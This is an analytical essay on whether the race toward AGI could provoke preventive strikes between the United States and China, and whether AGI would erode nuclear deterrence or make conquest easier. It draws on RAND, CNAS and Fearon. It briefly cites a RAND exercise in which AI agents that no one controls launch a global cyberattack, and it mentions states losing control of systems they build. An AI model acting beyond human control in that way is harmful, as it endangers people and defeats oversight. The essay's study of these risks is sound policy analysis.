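The most systematic study of the question is by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the same approach. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables:

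- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how effective the available ways of preventing it would be
- what those ways would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

An example shows how the four fit together. Suppose a government believes that a general war and being at the mercy of a hostile rival with AGI would be equally ruinous. If it waits, it faces ruin only if the rival's AGI is decisive and the rival uses it ruthlessly. If it attacks, it may start a general war, and even if it avoids one, it still faces the original danger unless the attack has stopped the rival's program.

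| Government's outlook | Rival's AGI would be decisive | Rival would use it ruthlessly | Attack would stop the program | Attack would start a general war | Chance of ruin if it waits | Chance of ruin if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 22% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Convinced | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 72% | 49% |
| Convinced, but expects to cause only a delay | 90% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 72% | 75% |
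| Convinced, but expects heavy retaliation | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| Undecided, considering sabotage | 50% | 50% | 20% | 2% | 25% | 22% |

Only the convinced government in the third row has a reason to bomb the program. It must believe that AGI would be decisive, that its rival would abuse it, and that an attack has a good chance of working without starting a general war. Burdette and Demelash similarly think leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected a permanent shift that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and thought they could prevent that shift without a general war.

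The last row shows why sabotage may be more likely than bombing. Sabotage has a smaller chance of stopping the program but carries much less risk of war, so even an undecided government might try it.

### How large a shift do leaders expect?

Burdette and Demelash find the risk of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. As of late 2026, these expectations are still forecasts. AI systems keep improving, but nobody has shown that a lead in AI would bring a decisive and lasting lead in military power.

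Experts also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. A leader who hears both forecasts has good reason to wait before risking a war.

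CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still need to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, which could prove unworkable in some cases. CNAS also found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley. If so, Chinese leaders may not yet hold the beliefs that would make attacking the United States attractive.

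Some American officials have taken AGI more seriously. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire it. The commission evidently believed that being first matters, but its advice was about building AGI, not attacking anyone else's program.

Doubt about the forecasts is therefore one of the main obstacles to a preventive attack, but it may not last. A rival's system could do something in public that convinces a skeptical government within weeks, and that government would then have to decide quickly whether to attack.

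It is also unclear when a state should strike. An early attack would risk war over a technology that might never work, while a late one might come after the rival already had AGI. CNAS divides the transition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But these phases may be hard to tell apart if no single observable event marks AGI's arrival.

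Gradual progress makes preventive war less likely under Powell's condition, because each step gives the leading state time to offer concessions and the other state time to catch up. Clark similarly expects less risk if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, and more if AI systems begin improving themselves very quickly. But leaders may not know whether progress will be gradual or sudden. If they think a point of no return is near but can't tell exactly where, they may decide to act too early rather than too late.

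### Would an attack work?

Today's most advanced AI systems depend on large numbers of specialized chips, usually in large data centers that are hard to hide. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect companies' huge new AI campuses to become high-value targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. This is good evidence that a state can hit data centers, but the war had begun for other reasons, and both countries were much easier for Iran to reach than China or the United States.

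Destroying buildings may only delay an AGI program. Researchers would keep their knowledge, and engineers can store copies of an AI system's code and trained model elsewhere. Iraq continued its nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. A state with many data centers would recover more easily than one that had lost its only large reactor.

A delay could be worth more in a race for AGI than it was in Iraq. Suppose China were six months behind the United States and expected the winner to gain a permanent lead. An attack that set American work back by a year would put China ahead. The same delay would be almost worthless if coming second mattered little. The value of an attack therefore depends on whether the attacker expects the winner's advantage to last, as well as on how much damage the bombs do.

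### What would it cost?

If attacked, the United States or China could retaliate with nuclear weapons or a large conventional war. No earlier preventive strike on a nuclear program carried a comparable risk, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The risk of retaliation is the main reason to think leaders would not attack even if they believed the forecasts.

A state could try to limit the consequences for itself by using sabotage or cyberattacks that its rival could not trace. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller sees untraceable attacks as a problem for deterrence, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify. (He is a different scholar from John Mueller, who doubts that nuclear weapons kept the Cold War peace.) Secrecy makes sabotage more tempting but may also make war less likely, since the victim can choose not to respond. Secrecy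 could also lead a government to blame the wrong country, or to mistake an accident at a data center for an attack.

### Do leaders think conflict is inevitable?

A country fears a rival's future strength mainly when it already expects the rival to misuse it, as with Israel and Iran. The most dangerous dispute between the United States and China is over Taiwan. A Chinese government that expected AGI to make American forces unbeatable might think it had to act on Taiwan before then, even if it never considered attacking American data centers. That would also be a preventive war, though both countries would probably describe it as a war about Taiwan.

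Katzke and Futerman collect statements in which influential Americans describe AI as a way to gain lasting superiority. Such statements give Chinese leaders more reason to fear demands they could not refuse. American promises of restraint would not help much, because the United States could break them once it was stronger. Declining states have often distrusted rising ones for the same reason.

### Protecting a monopoly

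Burdette and Demelash found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with AGI would already be ahead, but it would know what its own system could do, so it would have less reason to doubt the threat from a rival's. It might also have better weapons and intelligence, which could make an attack more likely to succeed and less likely to lead to a general war.

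In the earlier example, suppose a state with AGI is 90% sure that its rival's AGI would be decisive, and puts the chance that the rival would use it ruthlessly at 50%. An attack has a 70% chance of stopping the rival's program and a 10% chance of starting a general war. The chance of ruin is then 45% if the state waits and about 22% if it attacks. A doubtful government that had only read forecasts would not choose to attack.

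The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent, and the United States did not use it to attack the Soviet nuclear program. But early atomic bombs gave it a smaller advantage than some writers expect from AGI. If AGI did not protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, the owner would have to weigh preserving its monopoly against the risk of a ruinous war, as the United States had to.

### Is ambiguity the real danger?

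Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend. Unlike missiles, which can be counted, important advances in AI may be hidden in data and software. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

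Kreps proposes shortening the ambiguous period. Governments would have fewer chances to misjudge each other if AI developed quickly and they could follow its progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might then help by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. She acknowledges that a state might hide its progress to gain an advantage, and that leaders might trust a faulty simulation.

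Openness about AGI programs would help with wars that begin because the two sides disagree about who is stronger. But it could make preventive war more likely, because a rival that can see a large shift coming has a stronger motive to attack than one that only suspects it. Moving quickly would also leave less time for concessions. Openness should help most when the truth is reassuring, for example when a rival's program is further behind than intelligence agencies feared. It may also discourage a state from starting a dangerous program, as Debs and Monteiro found in their model of visible arms programs.

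Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if AI could never find and destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, a government might attack if it thought its rival was about to gain that ability. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports this argument, since Iraq no longer had a nuclear program. The table above also supports it, because the doubtful and the convinced governments could be looking at the same rival program.

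If AGI would be decisive, leaders need to be warned so that they can prepare or negotiate, but a leader who believes the warning has a stronger reason to attack. Clark calls this a trap and doesn't think informing leaders fully solves it. He thinks the risk of conflict probably ultimately depends on whether leaders become convinced of AGI's power. That goes too far, because even a convinced leader may think an attack would fail or not be worth the losses. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could make pressure to attack especially strong but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

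### How might officials respond?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack an AGI program, so the best direct evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president in a simulated meeting led by a National Security Advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and that the company wanted government support.

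The participants struggled to judge whether either claim was credible. They often proposed investing more money and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

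These results support Mueller's argument that beliefs matter, because people who received the same information made different recommendations. They are weaker evidence about whether a president would order an attack, since the participants faced no real consequences and the main findings do not include a recommendation to bomb. The exercise also couldn't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American breakthrough.

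RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario, Robot Insurgency, describes a global cyberattack by AI agents that no one controls. Participants playing senior American officials found that they first had to work out who or what was responsible. In a real crisis, a government that could not work this out might suspect a rival of an attack that no state had ordered.

A CNAS report recommends that the American government hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, included military strikes on Chinese data centers among the options to consider. At an event in September 2026, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called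 it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might later use them. Stokes was recommending preparation, not describing government policy, but Chinese planners may find it hard to ignore such a proposal from a former White House official.

In 2026 the United States and China have moved toward official talks on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after another summit, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. In its statement, China used the milder name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*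 (2026).

The incident channel could help if one side needs to explain an accident or deny responsibility for a cyberattack. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is encouraging that this channel came before a comparable crisis over AI. But better communication does not solve a commitment problem. If China feared what the United States would do with AGI in five years, promises made over the channel could not guarantee American restraint.

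### Could a deal remove the motive?

An agreement that limited the most dangerous projects would reduce the expected shift in power, as the 1994 agreement with North Korea did for a while. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China would both benefit from such an agreement. They describe the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather that neither raced and races only because it expects the other to. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. One reason to prefer that neither side races is that a state might lose control of the system it built, so even winning could be a disaster.

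Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds in a series of game models that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not follow human intentions, could create conditions for cooperation. This result depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously. A government that thinks the dangers are small and the military benefit is large would still want to race.

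Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, so cheating would be easier to spot. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are often so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Brundage takes a middle position, that governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has but would find it much harder to verify what the rival is using it for.

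Leaders may also reject a deal that would benefit them. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which applies Fearon's account of war to rapid progress in AI, suggests that national pride could make leaders very reluctant to give up any sovereignty, even when global coordination requires it.

### Making an attack less useful

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it down. The United States could take these measures without an agreement. They are meant to promote stability, much as the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War.

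Resilience makes an attack less likely to work. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over several protected data centers, so that destroying one or two would not stop it. In the table, the convinced government no longer gains from attacking if the attack's chance of stopping the program falls from 50% to 5%.

Better defenses against AI-enabled forces would make a government less afraid of its rival's AGI. If the convinced government lowered its estimate of the chance that this AGI would be decisive from 90% to 30%, its chance of ruin would be 24% if it waited and about 30% if it attacked. It would then have a reason to hold back even if the rival's data centers were still easy to destroy.

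The proposal conflicts with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to stop AI projects. Hardened data centers could also lead a rival that can no longer use sabotage to turn to missiles, a problem *Against racing to AGI* describes. Resilience would help prevent this only if it protected against missiles as well as cyberattacks. It would also take years to build, and a rival might be tempted to strike before the work was finished, as Schelling feared with missile defenses.

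Even so, resilience has an advantage over MAIM when leaders are unsure about AGI. MAIM works only if governments correctly judge when to attack and how their rivals will respond. A state that can survive an attack and cope with reaching AGI second does not have to make those judgments during a crisis.

### How likely is a war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of preventive war is "low in absolute terms". A 2025 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a similar verdict in its title, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are much more confident that a bid for dominance would provoke a response. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly predict sabotage, and most sabotage would not start a great-power war.

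Even a small added risk could make a great-power war much more likely than it would otherwise be. Suppose the ordinary risk is 0.5% a year, as in the example at the start, or about 5% over ten years. If the approach of AGI added a one-time 3% risk during that decade, the total would rise to nearly 8%. War would still be unlikely, but the risk would be more than 50% higher.

These judgments are based on scenarios and analogies because no state has yet faced this choice. They also depend on leaders weighing the risks with some care. The estimate would need to be higher if a government became convinced that a rival was months away from a permanent advantage, especially if it also thought a limited attack would succeed.

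## Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence or make conquest easier?

Once a state has AGI, the danger of war will depend partly on whether it can disarm a nuclear rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes two kinds of military dominance that AI might bring. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat or coerce others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Under a "strategic monopoly", it could also destroy or block its rivals' nuclear weapons, leaving them defenseless.

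In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's AI to superintelligence, and doubts that any of it would help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Fearon argues that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either a first strike that could reliably destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

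A first strike would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. AGI might be very good at finding them, but thousands of sensors, missiles and other machines would still have to work as intended. If the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

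A state also could not practice a surprise attack on another's entire arsenal, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate such an attack's chance of success.

A cyberattack might disable the rival's communications instead. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. The rival could also disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks and check orders against printed codes.

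Fearon thinks a nearly perfect missile defense is even less likely, because the other side can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver bombs without missiles, for example by smuggling them into the rival's cities. Russia's worries about American missile defenses seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Fearon also mentions Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, for which Ukrainian agents smuggled drones deep into Russia. But that raid also supports the worry that new weapons could destroy a country's nuclear forces, because it damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

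Fearon uses North Korea as his main example to argue that wealth gives a country little advantage against a nuclear state. North Korea's population is about 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet he considers it quite safe from invasion. If he is right, even explosive economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival. The example is imperfect because North Korea also avoided invasion for the 53 years between the Korean armistice and its first nuclear test. It was allied with China for most of that time, and its artillery threatened Seoul.

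China is better evidence that the number of warheads matters little for deterrence. According to AI Frontiers, China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against the United States' 3,700.

### Could AI find every weapon?

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers can't be counted on to "lift the fog of war", however powerful they become. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

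An AI system's information may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted a false report. To decide which reports to ignore, the system needs some theory of which sources to trust, and more reports of the same doubtful quality won't provide one.

The other is that the calculation may take so long that the launchers have moved by the time it finishes, making the answer useless. Many different arrangements of launchers could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out but also make the problem harder, and in the worst case the computation needed grows faster than anyone can add computing power.

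Lin points out that this second argument is strictly true only of the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and approximate answers often need far less computing. Approximate answers are more useful in conventional war than in nuclear war. A general may be satisfied with finding most of an enemy's tanks, but a state that finds most of its rival's nuclear missiles may still lose its cities to the rest.

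The defender can also try to make the problem harder. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which feed false radar signals and altered images to the other side's AI. Geist and Blumenthal had already judged in their 2019 essay *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces and can test countermeasures on them, whereas the attacker has to guess what it will face.

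The 2026 war with Iran gives this view some support. AI Frontiers reports that American forces used AI to help them hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Yet for months, Iranian crews kept trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find them. The comparison is imperfect because the AI was not AGI and the United States was not trying to destroy every launcher at once. But Iran was also much weaker than Russia or China.

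### Could the countermeasures cost too much?

Countermeasures protect a state only if it can afford them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have so far been physically possible but too expensive. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

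He illustrates this with missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can easily build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. But if AI cuts the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million per missile, the rival can't restore its deterrent by building more missiles, because each one costs ten times what the leader spends to stop it.

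The evidence that AI would cut costs tenfold is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by between half and 70%. A tenfold reduction would also require them to cut manufacturing costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale expects AI to make manufacturing and parts cheaper too, and expects bigger savings on military equipment, but the companies' accounts aren't evidence of savings on that scale.

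Cheap weapons would also solve only part of Fearon's problem. In the example with 100 launchers, aiming two weapons at each instead of one would raise the chance of destroying them all from 37% to 99%, as long as the failures are independent. The second weapon protects against the first one breaking down, but it wouldn't help if both were aimed at a decoy or the wrong location. The rival could also still smuggle a bomb past the satellites and interceptors.

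### How good would a first strike have to be?

A first strike that is too unreliable to tempt anyone in peacetime could still be dangerous in a crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for the peacetime decision. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* the value of winning and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if

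*πV* > (1 − *π*)*D*.

If the damage from retaliation would be 20 times the value of the prize, as in the earlier example of nuclear war over a territory, the strike is worthwhile only if it has a better than 95% chance of success.

In a crisis, a government also has to consider what happens if it waits and its rival attacks. Suppose being attacked first would do as much damage as a failed strike. The table shows how likely the rival's attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting.

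| Chance that a first strike would disarm the rival | How likely the rival's attack must seem |
|---|---|
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 6% |

Even if AGI raised a disarming first strike's chance of success from 20% to 80%, that would not justify attacking a rival that seemed peaceful. But a government could decide to attack when it was much less frightened than it would otherwise have to be. The rival could make the same calculation and might launch early for fear of being disarmed.

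Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but sees more risk from mutual fear in an intense crisis, and he proposes making second-strike forces harder to destroy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger". Fearon could be right about what AGI can do and still be too optimistic about how governments would behave.

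*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a darker conclusion, that no threat of retaliation would restrain the race to build AGI. But its model assumes that the first state to get AGI will dominate its rival in every domain. If the rival's nuclear weapons survived, the state with AGI would still have to fear retaliation. The model therefore assumes that they would not survive, which Fearon disputes.

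### The dangers of restoring deterrence

Some ways to protect a nuclear arsenal would make accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a government afraid AGI-guided drones might kill its president could let more officers order a launch. It could also build a "dead hand", a system that launches missiles automatically unless someone keeps telling it not to. Fearon's suggestion that states could hide bombs in a rival's territory has a similar problem. If the rival found one, that could cause a crisis at least as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

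States that trust their second-strike forces have less reason to take such risks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The article suggests that this helps explain why Russia has shown more interest than the United States in nuclear-armed drones. It also argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much before they learn its limits. The article considers specific uses of AI rather than AGI, but the same tendency would make the first few years of AGI especially dangerous.

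Countermeasures also might not be ready in those years. States need time to build submarines and launchers, so a sudden advance could leave a deterrent weak for a while. The attacker would usually need time as well. If it had to launch thousands of satellites, for example, its rival could watch and would have several years to respond. A new way of breaking into military networks would give much less warning, because a state could use it without building anything its rival could see.

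### What if AGI could do anything?

Fearon's case relies partly on today's engineering, but a system far more intelligent than people might find methods nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation rather than a single new weapon.

Fearon calls this kind of debate "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If one person says a state could smuggle bombs past a perfect missile defense, another can answer that AGI would detect all smuggling. Fearon thinks a debate that allows any capability can't guide policy. If AGI could do anything, the only rational response would be to destroy work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for it would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with that much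 power.

Fearon suggests asking what AGI could not do. For example, if a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, AGI can't determine the result before the order goes out. That limit comes from missing information, so it applies to a more intelligent system too. A launcher crew that chooses its route at random can likewise hide where it will go next, but sensors might still detect where it is now. Fearon's argument is weaker for hiding the current position of submarines and launchers, because how well a state can do that depends on engineering.

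Goldstein and Salib take a similar view but leave the question open. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate its possible effects, and the second most common is to assume it will have godlike powers. Fearon's approach is a sensible way to choose a policy now, but it doesn't prove that a disarming strike will always be impossible.

### War over other people's territory

Nuclear weapons deter an invasion of the country that has them much better than they deter a war somewhere else. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize "marginal territory", and says this would be nothing particularly new in the history of military technology. That concession matters a great deal for the likelihood of great-power war, because such wars have started outside the great powers' own territory. The great powers went to war in 1914 after an attack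 on Serbia and in 1939 after an attack on Poland, and American and Chinese armies fought each other over Korea.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere. They also expect a state with AGI to start more proxy wars. These would become great-power wars only if the other side sent its own forces, but leaders may be overconfident that they could control escalation. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, criticizes the usual version of the paradox for relying too much on the nuclear stalemate to prevent unintentional escalation.

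### Would AGI favor attack?

Fearon guesses that AGI will favor defense in conventional war once more than one state has it. To take territory, attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons would make them easier to kill. AGI could also improve mines. Attackers would have better weapons too, but Fearon sees no reason to expect these to help attackers more than defenders, who would be firing at exposed troops.

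His two examples of drone warfare suggest that the effect of drones depends heavily on who has them. In 2020, drones helped Azerbaijan take territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces that had little to match them. In Ukraine, where both sides have used huge numbers of drones, they have helped defenders stop attacks. This fits Fearon's prediction, but the two wars also differed in many other ways, so they can't confirm it.

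AGI would probably also make it easier to break into an enemy's military networks. If both sides could do this, neither could be sure that its own systems would work. Fearon thinks this might be "a mild force for peace", because a complicated attack would become riskier. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. The effect therefore depends on what leaders suspect, since they have reason to be cautious if they think the enemy may be inside their networks but may be overconfident if they have found no sign of it.

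A one-sided lead could remove this caution. Suppose only one state could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its rival's communications. Fearon says this could greatly strengthen that state's conventional operations, at least for a short time, but he doesn't know whether the scenario is realistic. The rival could prepare by keeping backup communications.

As with Germany's tanks in 1940, such a lead would be most dangerous if the rival didn't believe in it or if the leading state expected to lose it soon. Disbelief seems quite likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. AI Frontiers also warns that many people now believe AI rewards whoever strikes first, and compares this belief to the mistaken faith in attack before 1914.

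### The military balance over Taiwan

In a war over Taiwan, both American and Chinese forces would be vulnerable to missiles. The United States would rely heavily on aircraft carriers and a few large air bases, mainly in Japan and on Guam. Fearon says the vulnerability of American forces in the region is "already a big problem". China would have to send its invasion force across a strait about 80 miles wide at its narrowest point, where missiles, mines and drones could sink many of its ships.

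Better targeting would therefore help Taiwan and the United States once an invasion fleet had sailed. But it might help China in the first hours of the war, if Chinese missiles could destroy American aircraft on the ground before those aircraft could attack the fleet. AGI could make Taiwan harder to conquer and still make war more likely, because a larger advantage from striking first shrinks the bargaining range.

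Fearon recommends protecting conventional missiles the way states protect nuclear ones, by dispersing them among submarines, trucks and bombers. AGI could make the missiles harder to protect, but he thinks the defender could use AGI to respond. If China used AGI to improve its targeting before the United States had dispersed its forces, though, an attack would look more tempting. An invasion would look harder if the United States and Taiwan adapted first, but Chinese leaders might then want to act before the balance got worse for them.

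Either side would need time to turn a lead in AI into better forces. AGI might design a new missile quickly, but factories would still have to produce it and soldiers learn to use it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that militaries would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. Fearon suggests that the biggest military advantage may go to the state that uses AGI to make its arms industry much more productive. China already has the larger manufacturing sector, so an American lead in AI would not necessarily become a lead in missiles.

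### Do Taiwan's chips make war more likely?

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including most of those that American companies use to train AI. China is unlikely to invade just to capture the factories, because it probably could not keep them running. The factories need foreign machinery, software, chemicals and technical help. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable.

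Taiwan's chips may discourage war because losing them would damage economies everywhere, including China's. People who make this argument often call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield".

But only the damage China expects to suffer itself deters it from attacking. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and China has been trying to make its own. The more it succeeds, the less it would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped working. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead through AGI, they might even see an advantage in cutting off the American supply of chips. This would do little to stop an existing system, because the chips already in American data centers would keep working. It could slow the construction of new data centers, but it would risk war with the United States.

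America's dependence on Taiwanese chips gives it a stronger reason to defend the island, which may deter China, but also a stronger reason to avoid a war that would destroy the factories. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. As more production leaves Taiwan, China would gain less from cutting off the supply, but the United States would also have less at stake in Taiwan.

AGI would probably give the United States and China more reason both to avoid a war over Taiwan and to fight one, because chips would be worth more to any state that could use them to run AGI. Restraint seems more likely while both countries rely on Taiwan's chip factories and neither expects a permanent lead. Chips did not cause the dispute, since China claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced ones, but they could affect when Chinese leaders think a war would be worth fighting.
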